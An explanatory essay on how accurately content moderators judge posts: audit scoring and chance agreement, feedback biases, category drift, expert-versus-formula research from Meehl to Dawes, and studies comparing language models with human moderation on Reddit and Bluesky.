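The Phoenix contractor scored its moderators on "accuracy", meaning how often auditors agreed with them. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions. A second employee of the contractor reviewed them, and Facebook's own staff checked some of those reviews. The target was 95%, and the site was at about 92% when Newton wrote. A moderator who removed the right post but cited the wrong rule lost points. One moderator called the number fake, because if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct.

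Even two people who aren't reading the posts can agree on most of them. Suppose two moderators each approve 90% of a queue at random. They will both approve 81% of the posts and both remove 1%, so they will agree on 82%. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe how the image-sharing platform corrects for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

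κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. An agreement rate of 92% can look much better than it is. If the two moderators agreed on 92% of posts while still approving 90% each, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Pinterest measures correctness separately, by comparing moderators' decisions with a "golden set" of posts labelled by specialists. If moderators agree with one another but not with the golden set, they probably share a misreading of the policy. If they disagree with one another, the policy may be ambiguous or the training may have failed. Comparison with the golden set is much better feedback than agreement with one auditor. But the specialists label posts by the intent of the written policy, so moderators can learn from the labels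 how Pinterest interprets its rules, not whether a particular user was joking.

Small audits also make the score noisy. With 55 audited decisions a week, a moderator who agrees with the auditors 97% of the time in the long run would miss a 95% target in almost one week in four, and one who agrees only 92% of the time would meet it in about one week in six. If one post in 20 is ambiguous, the weekly audit includes about three of the moderator's 75 ambiguous decisions. The moderator would need a long time to learn anything subtle from three cases a week, especially if the rules change in the meantime.

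Appeals supply more cases, but only from users who choose to appeal. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, warns that appealed decisions often differ from decisions in general and that appeals mainly help to find wrongful removals. A user whose post stays up has no reason to appeal, so a post wrongly left up is reviewed again only if someone reports it or an auditor happens to pick it.

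Suppose a moderator wrongly removes 20 posts and wrongly leaves up 20. Eight users successfully appeal their removals, and a complaint brings one of the other 20 posts back to the moderator. The moderator sees eight errors of one kind and one of the other, and reasonably concludes that they are too strict. If they become more lenient, they will get fewer successful appeals but wrongly leave up more posts, an error they rarely find out about.

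A single disaster can make a team quicker to act. A few years before the interviews at FanBase, far-right extremists had used its chat rooms to plan a violent attack. One moderator said that acting too readily was better than someone dying and FanBase ending up in the newspaper. That may be right. But everyone at the company knew about the attack, and nobody had a comparable record of harmless rooms that the team had closed, so the moderators couldn't tell how much harm their caution was doing.

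### Does the category itself move?

A moderator's idea of what counts as a violation might also drift as the mix of posts changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200 dots. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. A second group saw a constant share of blue dots, and its answers hardly changed.

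The effect appeared even when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid people to stay consistent. When the researchers made blue dots more common, the category of blue narrowed. Categories also widened with more complex material. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, people acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

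This could plausibly happen in moderation. If software removes more of the blatant abuse before a person sees it, moderators may begin to see merely rude posts as harassment. However, software can also keep harmless posts out of the queue, so the share of violations in it could rise or fall. None of these experiments used moderators, and nobody seems to have published a test on moderators since.

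The effect may not carry over, because it depends on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. When people got no feedback, their category of "blue" widened as before. When they were told after every dot whether they were right, the category narrowed, and they missed even some of the bluest dots. The researchers propose that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and say "blue" less readily.

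Professionals also show such shifts. Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists and airport security staff missed more targets when targets were rare. They also cite an experiment on fingerprint matching in which examiners' categories narrowed only when they received feedback. Moderators get something between feedback and no feedback, since auditors check a small share of their decisions and the results come later. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of such intermittent feedback are unknown, so it would be rash to assume that moderators become stricter as abuse becomes rarer.

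An employer could look for drift by putting posts with known verdicts into the ordinary queue, a method TSPA calls reverse quality sampling. If the same moderators remove more of these posts in June than they did in January, and the rule hasn't changed, their standard has become stricter. The change need not be bad, since a forum that has got rid of threats might reasonably decide to act on insults as well. But its members or managers should make that decision, and a moderator whose sense of "harassment" has shifted doesn't know there is a decision to make.

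### Repeated exposure to false claims

Another possible effect of exposure is that moderators become more likely to believe claims they have seen before. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, with 199 employees of TaskUs, a moderation contractor, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the increase was similar for true and false headlines.

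The researchers had registered their plan in advance. A second experiment, with 239 moderators, found the effect again for false headlines and tested a remedy. When moderators rated the headlines' accuracy when they first saw them, instead of how interesting they were, repetition no longer made the false ones more believable. So moderators may be most at risk of coming to believe false claims when they are checking posts for something other than truth, such as nudity or a banned word.

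A single repetition increases belief in a claim by only about three percentage points, and a moderator who believes a false claim may still moderate it correctly. But moderators may see a popular falsehood hundreds of times, and the experiments don't show how much the effect would grow. Newton met Phoenix employees who had come to doubt the official account of the September 11 attacks or parts of the history of the Holocaust. They blamed the material they reviewed, but a dozen interviews aren't enough to establish the cause.

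### Contractors and volunteers

A moderator with years of practice can still lack the background to judge a particular post. The moderators in India whom Chatterjee interviewed reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. In her own interviews, the researcher Sarah Roberts heard sharp complaints about the quality of outsourced Indian moderation (Oxford Internet Institute, 2019). The complaints are not error counts, and some may reflect prejudice. Still, a Facebook manager gave Newton a similar reason for hiring in the United States, which was that American moderators were more likely to understand the country-specific slang that bullying and hate speech often involve.

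A moderator in Phoenix may share a user's nationality but know nothing about the gaming forum where the user posts. A volunteer who has spent years there knows the running jokes, remembers who has quarrelled with whom, and can watch how people respond after a decision. This gives them better cues and faster feedback than a contractor who reviews a stream of unrelated posts. Local knowledge matters even more in minority languages, in which, according to Stenzel and colleagues, platforms invest very little.

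TSPA's *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams* notes that volunteer moderators may receive no training and that it's unrealistic to expect high consistency between groups. The feedback they get can also mislead them. If a volunteer keeps removing posts by newcomers with an unfamiliar sense of humour, the newcomers leave, and the remaining members approve of the moderation. When a senior volunteer reverses a junior one's decision, the reversal may reflect rank as much as a better reading of the post.

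None of these studies compares the accuracy of contractors and volunteers. A fair comparison would give both groups the same posts, first without the surrounding thread and then with it. If contractors did as well as volunteers once they saw the thread, platforms could fix much of the problem by redesigning the review screen to show it. If volunteers still did better, their knowledge of the community would be the more likely explanation.

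### Which parts of the job could support skill?

Like nurses and auditors, moderators can be expert at one task and poor at another on the same shift. The table shows how well six moderation tasks meet the conditions for skilled intuition.

| Task | Cues | How the moderator could learn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising gore | Strong and visible in the image | Usually obvious on a second look |
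| Identifying a malicious link | Good, in the link and the account's data | A virus checker, within minutes |
| Predicting how the platform reads its own rule | Good while the rule stays the same | Explained audits and posts with known verdicts |
| Telling a joke from a threat in a familiar community | Often good, in the users' history | Replies, or asking the user |
| Telling a joke from a threat among strangers | Present, perhaps, but unfamiliar or out of view | Seldom possible |
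| Choosing between groups whose values conflict | No agreed answer for them to point to | Not from any outcome |

Moderators have the best chance of learning good judgement when identifying malicious links, because a virus checker soon shows whether the link was malicious, whatever the moderator decided. But good conditions for learning don't always make intuition valuable, since a platform with a reliable checker can simply use the checker. Human skill is more promising for telling jokes from threats in a familiar community, where the cues are hard to write down and a moderator who stays and asks questions can find out what at least some of the messages meant.

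Even for gore, where a quick reaction seems safest to trust, the reaction shows only that the image is gory. Whether the image breaks the rules may depend on who posted it and why, as with a news photograph of a war. Reactions can also change with exposure. A senior moderator at FanBase, who had spent six years in such work, told researchers that trauma from a previous job had left him unable to watch certain kinds of violence against women, even in PG-13 films.

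## Why do simple formulas often predict better than experts?

Even a moderator who has learned a task well may do worse at it than a simple formula, which is any fixed calculation that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for almost a century, mainly in medicine, mental health, education and criminal justice, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. None of the comparisons below involved moderators, so how far they apply to moderation depends on why the formulas did well.

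### From one parole study to 136 comparisons

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl (1996) describe in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each, he checked 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

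In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, after a later researcher corrected the statistics in one of them. In several, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. For example, college counsellors in a 1943 study predicted new students' grades from interviews, test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about the students' lives. An equation that used only the school record and one aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well and men's grades better.

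Formulas could also make good use of impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the formula was a 30-item scale, and many of the items were the kind of vague judgements about a patient's character that psychiatrists routinely made. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale placed about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff.

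Meehl's book alarmed many clinicians and prompted much new research. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while 65 showed no clear difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same studies gives the counts as 64, 8 and 64. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct.

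The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so they don't reveal a type of problem that clinicians handle best. Clinicians' experience and training made little difference to the result. If anything, the clinicians had an advantage, because no study gave the formula more information than they had and most gave it less. Grove and Meehl argue that the formula is the better choice even when the two are equally accurate, since it usually costs less to use.

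The reviewers excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula had to cover everyone. Those comparisons would have been unfair, because clinicians might have done better just by skipping the ambiguous cases. But each study's result is an average over clear and ambiguous cases, so a formula that did better overall could still have done worse on the ambiguous ones.

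### Clinicians against models of themselves

Researchers normally need cases with known outcomes to find the best weights for a formula. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula built without any outcomes could predict better than experts. His data covered 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic (with conditions such as schizophrenia) or neurotic (with milder conditions such as anxiety). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI.

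For each psychologist, Goldberg used regression to find the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The calculation did not use the diagnoses, so it modelled the psychologist, not the illness. He then measured how strongly the psychologist's ratings and the model's ratings each correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

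Twenty-five of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they imitated. The margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists, but most models also did better on new patients. When Goldberg built the models from half of the cases and tested them on the other half, 86% did better. When he built them from a tenth of the cases, 72% did.

A model of an expert's judgement can predict better than the expert because it leaves out the noise. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, but the model always applies the same weights. Kahneman and Klein consider noise the only plausible explanation. Another of Goldberg's results supports them. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical model.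 A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already cancelled much of the noise.

However, a simple formula chosen using the known diagnoses did better than all of the models. It added three of the scores, subtracted two and reached 0.44. A platform that knows how its cases turned out should therefore base its formula on those outcomes, and model its moderators' judgements only when it doesn't know them.

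Later studies have mostly agreed with Goldberg. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of realistic decisions in medicine, business, education and other fields, and found that models of the judges predicted better than the judges themselves. The models' advantage was larger when predictions were checked against an objective outcome, such as a bankruptcy, than against a test score or somebody's opinion. The paper found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the judge's expertise.

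The exceptions included ten clinicians who estimated people's IQs from inkblot tests and did better than their own models, by 0.14 in one comparison and 0.17 in another. But five students beat their models by 0.19 on the same task, so doing better than one's model isn't a reliable sign of expertise.

### Why crude weights are often enough

If a model keeps a psychologist's knowledge and drops the noise, the psychologist's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested this, and Dawes describes the results in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In several data sets, including Goldberg's, they replaced the judges' weights with random ones. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour, and put all the cues on a common scale.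 They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlation between predictions and outcomes in four of their comparisons.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
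| Graduate students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

On average, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, and equal weights did better than the models in every row of the table. The judges evidently knew which way each cue pointed, but the table offers little evidence that they knew how much each one mattered.

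Equal weights also beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows. The fitted weights probably reflected chance patterns in the cases used for fitting, the same problem that held regression back against take-the-best. Dawes estimated that a researcher may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better than equal weights on new cases. Goldberg had 78 cases per cue, but the studies of grades had only nine.

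Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas. This is consistent with Dawes, whose method puts the cues on a common scale before adding them. American graduate applicants, for example, might have a test score between 500 and 800 and a grade average between 3 and 4, so grades would barely affect a raw sum of the two.

Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and recording relevant information but bad at combining it. His best example is a study of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. Expert doctors recorded the features they saw on each slide and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when combined in a regression.

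A moderator might likewise be good at noticing that a user is joking with a friend, or that an insult has a real target, but bad at weighing these against each other. A platform could ask moderators to record such features separately, then combine them with a formula instead of relying on the moderator's overall impression.

### Where unmodelled intuition would appear

These results leave open whether an expert has some insight that a formula lacks. The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, gives researchers a way to look for it. They fit two linear formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. An equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

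r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the verdicts and the outcomes.
- Rₑ measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues.
- Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own verdicts from the cues. Researchers usually call it consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the best formula does.
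- C is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to explain. It is positive when the judge tends to depart from their usual weighting in the same direction as the outcome departs from its formula.

Suppose a moderator predicts how much harm a series of threatening posts will cause, with G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7 and Rₛ = 0.6. These invented figures describe someone who weighs the cues well but inconsistently. If C is zero, the moderator's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. A model of the moderator applies the same weights every time, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term of the equation is zero, and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

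The moderator can match the formula's accuracy only through C. With these figures, the two square roots multiply to about 0.57, so the moderator's accuracy is 0.38 + 0.57C. That exceeds 0.63 only if C is above about 0.44.

C would be positive if the moderator's intuition captured something useful that the formula missed. The moderator might recognise an old joke between two users, which nobody had recorded as a cue. Or they might combine recorded cues in a way that simple addition can't reproduce, for example by treating "europoor" as harmless only when "fellow" comes before it.

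In practice, C is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 task settings, most of them in laboratories. On average, C was 0.05, and accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. C was higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03). It was also higher when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth think that judges who had to find or infer the cues were using information that the researchers had left out.

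This suggests that a moderator who can open the thread and look around has a better chance of adding something than one who sees only an isolated post. But the models still predicted better than the people in every group that Karelaia and Hogarth examined, including the experts. Their calculation somewhat favours the models because, as they point out, a proper test would use new cases.

The C that a judge needs to beat the model varies with the task. Goldberg's typical psychologist, with a G of 0.68, an Rₑ of 0.46 and an Rₛ of 0.77, needed a C of about 0.13. This is lower than in the example of the threatening posts because the cues were weaker and the psychologists were more consistent. The typical psychologist's actual C was 0.08, so the model predicted better.

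A low C doesn't prove that a judge has no insight. The part of the judge's verdicts that a linear formula can't explain contains both insight and noise, and more noise lowers the correlation. A moderator who recognises old jokes, but whose verdicts also vary with fatigue, could have a C close to zero.

Researchers can sometimes identify the insight. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, reanalysed Goldberg's data and found that the psychologists considered how spread out a patient's scores were. If two patients had the same average on the scales linked to psychosis, the one with a single very high score was more likely to be psychotic. This made sense, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. When Ganzach added the spread to the best formula, its correlation with the diagnoses on new cases rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one test and from 0.41 to 0.45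 in another.

The gain was small, but it came from a pattern in the psychologists' judgement that earlier searches for a better formula had missed. The result also shows that C depends on which formula a researcher uses, because once somebody adds the judge's insight to the formula, the judge no longer has that advantage. A platform could learn from its moderators in the same way, by studying the cases where they depart from the formula and turn out to be right.

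Judges can also improve by weighing the cues better or more consistently. In studies of learning, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved most when someone told them how the cues were related to the outcome. They found no evidence that learning only the outcome of each case helped. The studies mostly used short laboratory tasks, averaging about 100 trials, so seeing outcomes over many years may still help. But the findings suggest that an auditor who marks a moderator's decision wrong should also explain which features of the post mattered.

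### Bias, noise and a bail court

Rₛ measures consistency only indirectly. A moderator who followed a stable but complicated rule would have a low Rₛ without contradicting themselves. Measuring noise directly requires several judgements of the same case, as when Ben judged the same six posts in two rounds.

When judgements are numbers, one can calculate how much of the error is noise. Suppose five moderators predict how many of the next 100 replies to a post will be abusive. They say 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and the answer turns out to be 40. Their errors are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squares of these errors, is 150. It splits exactly into two parts:

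mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, here 10, so bias² is 100. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how far they spread around their average. Noise² is the average squared distance from that average, here 50.

If the platform replaced the five predictions with their average, 50, the noise would disappear and the mean squared error would fall from 150 to 100, even though the prediction would still be 10 too high. So averaging can reduce the error without anyone knowing the right answer or correcting the bias. This is probably why averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists worked, and why modelling each psychologist separately also worked.

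Yes-or-no verdicts can't be averaged in this way, and making them more consistent improves accuracy only when most moderators are right about the case. If 60% of moderators would wrongly remove a certain joke, assigning the post to one of them at random gives the joke a 40% chance of staying up, while always following the majority guarantees its removal. The majority is most likely to be wrong in ambiguous cases.

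A noise audit measures how much verdicts vary when the case stays the same. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with real decisions by matching similar bail cases and comparing the rulings. It covered 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, where 21 magistrates decided whether to release defendants on a personal bond, which requires no cash up front. The same magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time.

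Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, which would be true if grants and refusals were about equally common among the matched cases. Across the whole data set, however, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, and two people who each refused that share at random would agree 71% of the time. The gap between 76% and 55% is therefore more informative than either figure alone. It suggests a defendant's chances depended a good deal on which magistrate heard the case.

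Some of this variation may not be noise, because the cases were similar but not identical. The researchers also modelled each magistrate with small decision trees, which are short series of simple questions, and looked for rulings that every good tree got wrong. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the records for a sample of them and traced every one to an error in the data, charges outside the county that were missing from the data, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. A ruling that looked arbitrary in the data could therefore have had a good reason.

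Much of the disagreement was also systematic. The researchers estimated disagreement between two of the magistrates at 94% for defendants aged 24 or younger. A separate model of each magistrate, like Goldberg's models of psychologists, would preserve that difference because it would reproduce how each one usually treats young defendants. Only a shared formula or guideline could remove it. Similarly, if one moderator habitually removes rude jokes and another keeps them, making each perfectly consistent would not help the users whose posts happen to reach the stricter one.

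A platform could run a cleaner audit than the Texas study by sending the same posts, with the same surrounding threads, to several moderators who don't know one another's verdicts. It would still have to work out how much of the disagreement came from noise and how much from differing values.

### What a formula needs

Most of the real-world evidence comes from tasks with weak cues and a measurable outcome. Even the best linear formula in Goldberg's data correlated only 0.46 with the diagnoses. Weak cues favour formulas because people easily overlook them or apply them unevenly, while a formula applies them the same way every time. But when cues are weak, a formula that beats experts can still predict poorly, so a platform that replaced its moderators with one might make only somewhat fewer mistakes.

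Inconsistency reduces people's accuracy less when the cues are strong. In the field studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgements were more consistent when the cues predicted the outcome better. This fits the interview accounts of fire commanders, who work with strong cues, though the commanders were not compared with a formula in those interviews.

A formula also needs somebody to turn the cues into inputs. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors did this by examining the slides. If nobody has coded the fact that two users are friends, no weighting of the other cues can make up for it. A formula likewise can't allow for exceptional facts that its designers never thought to include.

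Fitting a formula's weights requires enough similar past cases with known outcomes. Using equal weights requires fewer cases, and Dawes argued that equal weights can work even when nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people agree whether each cue should raise or lower the score. But without a measured outcome, nobody can check how well the formula works. Moderation has this problem whenever a platform removes a post, because no one learns what harm the post would have done.

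Finally, the conditions have to stay fairly stable. A formula fitted before "gammon" became an insult would have kept treating the word as harmless until somebody updated it. A moderator who follows British politics could have noticed the change within weeks. But moderators can also imagine changes that haven't happened, so their sense that "this time is different" needs checking too.

These requirements make the research much more relevant to predicting harm than to interpreting a rule. Suppose a platform wants to predict which heated threads will lead to threats. It has many past threads, knows what happened in many of them, and can record cues such as the number of earlier disputes between the users. This resembles Burgess's parole study, and the evidence gives good reason to expect that a formula would do at least as well as a moderator's impression.

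No later event will reveal whether the user who sent eleven civil replies to the same woman was harassing her. A formula fitted to the team's past decisions could predict how the team would probably rule, and it would treat the next such user in the same way, which has some value to users who expect equal treatment. But a high correlation with past rulings would show only that the formula had reproduced the team's reading of the rule. If the team had always read "harassment" too narrowly, the formula would apply the same narrow reading every time.

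## How do moderators and AI systems compare on ambiguous posts?

Somebody had to turn each case into inputs for the formulas that beat clinicians. Language models largely remove that step because they read the post directly, along with the rule and whatever else the platform supplies. They make fewer crude errors than keyword filters. It is harder to say whether they also judge ambiguous posts better than moderators, because in most published comparisons the two sides had different information or one side's verdicts were used as the right answers.

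### Who reverses whom on Reddit

Alipour and colleagues collected five years of logs from 24 subreddits, containing about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. People made 56% of these decisions and bots made the rest. The researchers called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions.

In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, nearly always to approve what the bot had removed. Only 8% began and ended with a person. Most of the disputes were therefore people reversing filters that removed too much, as in the europoor case.

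The 87% may not be exact. Alipour and colleagues also report that 54% of the actions in disputed cases came from disputes involving only human moderators. For both figures to be true, these disputes would need to average more than 27 actions each, which seems unlikely.

Disputed comments also aren't always ambiguous. Almost 40% of the comments entered the logs because moderators had put a whole thread under review. If one moderator removes a thread and another restores it, every comment in it can count as disputed, even the harmless ones.

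Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had been moderating for 51 days longer than that colleague, on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small gap among moderators whose joining dates go back to 2012. The confidence interval (37 to 65 days, from 11,587 reversals) implies that individual gaps were often a year or two in either direction, so newcomers must often have reversed veterans.

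### Six language models on the same cases

The researchers then gave six language models 24,000 of the cases, split evenly between disputed and undisputed ones and between final approvals and final removals. Each model saw the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to answer "approve" or "remove". The researchers treated the last action in the log as the correct answer.

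The models' scores are in macro-F1, which builds on precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of the comments due for removal that the model removed). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. Suppose 50 of 100 comments should be removed, and a model removes 60, including 35 of those 50. Its precision is 0.58, its recall is 0.70 and its F1 for removals is 0.64. Of its 40 approvals, 25 are correct, which gives an F1 of 0.56 for approvals and a macro-F1 of 0.60. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50. Removing everything would score 0.33, because the F1 for approvals would be zero.

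| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

On cases that moderators disputed among themselves, the best of the six models did barely better than chance, and four did worse than chance. But the models also did poorly on cases that no moderator had disputed, scoring about 0.60. This may be partly because the comment often didn't contain enough information to predict the decision. For example, if moderators removed a comment because they were removing its whole thread, no reader could tell that from the comment.

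The models did almost as well on disputes involving a bot as on the undisputed human cases. Replacing a community's keyword filter with one of these models would probably avoid some of the filter's mistakes, but with scores of 0.56 to 0.60, the model would also make many mistakes.

The low scores on undisputed cases with a bot are partly a result of the scoring, which treated the bot's removal as the right answer when nobody had checked it. A model that approved the comment about scrolling "like an idiot" would lose a point even though it had read the comment correctly.

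The scores can't be used to compare models with people either. Since the last action always counts as correct, a moderator overruled by a colleague would score zero on such cases, far below any of the models, just for having acted first. A comparison would require showing the same isolated comments to moderators who hadn't seen them before.

Alipour and colleagues argue that disputes among people are inherently harder and that better models may not be enough. They base this on a measure of how much the text helps to predict the verdict:

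PVI = log₂ p(verdict given the text) − log₂ p(verdict)

The first probability comes from a classifier that has read the comment, and the second is how common the verdict is overall. If moderators remove half of all comments and the classifier gives a removed comment an 80% chance of removal, the PVI is about 0.68. A negative PVI means the classifier gave the actual verdict a lower probability than its overall rate. Moderators removed one disputed comment that said "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, which means the classifier gave removal only about a 7% chance.

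Most people who saw only that sentence would probably approve it too. The low PVI shows that the text didn't contain the reason for the removal in a form this classifier could use. The moderators could open the thread, and a model that could also open it might do much better, so the result is better evidence about isolated comments than about the limits of models.

The study has other limits as a guide to late 2026. Its logs stop in November 2022, so the bots in them were mostly keyword filters. All six models are well behind the best now available. The communities had chosen to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism.

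### Newer models and the use of past decisions

Giving a newer model more context has helped only slightly. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) lists published results on PluRule, a test built from pairs of Reddit comments. The comments in each pair come from the same discussion, but only one broke a particular subreddit rule. For each comment, the model must name the rule it broke or say that it broke none. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 55.0% of the time when it saw only the comment, and 57.7% with the most helpful selection of context. Always answering "no rule broken" would be right 50% of the time.

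GPT-5.2 did better than its small margin over 50% suggests. Given only the comment, it named the exact rule for 41% of the violations, whereas always answering "no violation" would miss all of them. It got no credit for noticing a violation but citing the wrong rule, a mistake that also lost the Phoenix moderators points. Still, it wrongly flagged 31% of the acceptable comments, which would be a serious problem in a live forum.

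Mazzoni and Failla tested whether past decisions help. They used Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. In the six largest communities, Jev chose correctly 52.7% of the time when it had only the written rules. When they added the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit, with the moderators' decisions, it chose correctly 65.1% of the time. Across all the communities in the test, the gain was smaller, from 48.4% to 53.6%. Laya, a second model of this type, gained almost nothing on Reddit.

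A volunteer who has spent years in a forum also remembers how the team ruled on similar posts. Jev's results suggest that a platform can give a model part of this history by looking up old cases, but the model would then learn the team's old mistakes as well.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, had less success using similar cases as examples on Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. When they showed models the most similar posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations, the models flagged too many posts, probably because all the similar examples were violations and the safe examples came from a separate collection. When Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev on text versions of the same Bluesky posts, they included both safe and unsafe posts among the similar cases, and its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%.

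Majumdar and colleagues also compared newer models with Bluesky's live moderation, which combines software and people. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 random posts, and a third settled their disagreements. Together they judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The researchers gave the models Bluesky's written policy and the detailed rules of a moderation company that Bluesky uses.

| System | Share of unsafe posts found | Share of flags that were correct |
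|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Bluesky's live moderation | 12% | 100% |

The models found far more unsafe posts, but this doesn't show that they judge posts better than moderators do. Bluesky's moderators probably never saw most of these posts, so the models' advantage may simply be that they can read everything. The sample also contains so few unsafe posts that finding one more raises the share found by about four percentage points.

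A second set of 1,000 posts is closer to the ambiguous cases. These posts were unlabelled but resembled ones that Bluesky had labelled. The researchers judged 35% of them unsafe. Gemini 3.5 flagged 87% of those, and 80% of all its flags were correct. Again, the researchers, not trained moderators, decided the correct answers, and neither they nor the AI had the surrounding conversation.

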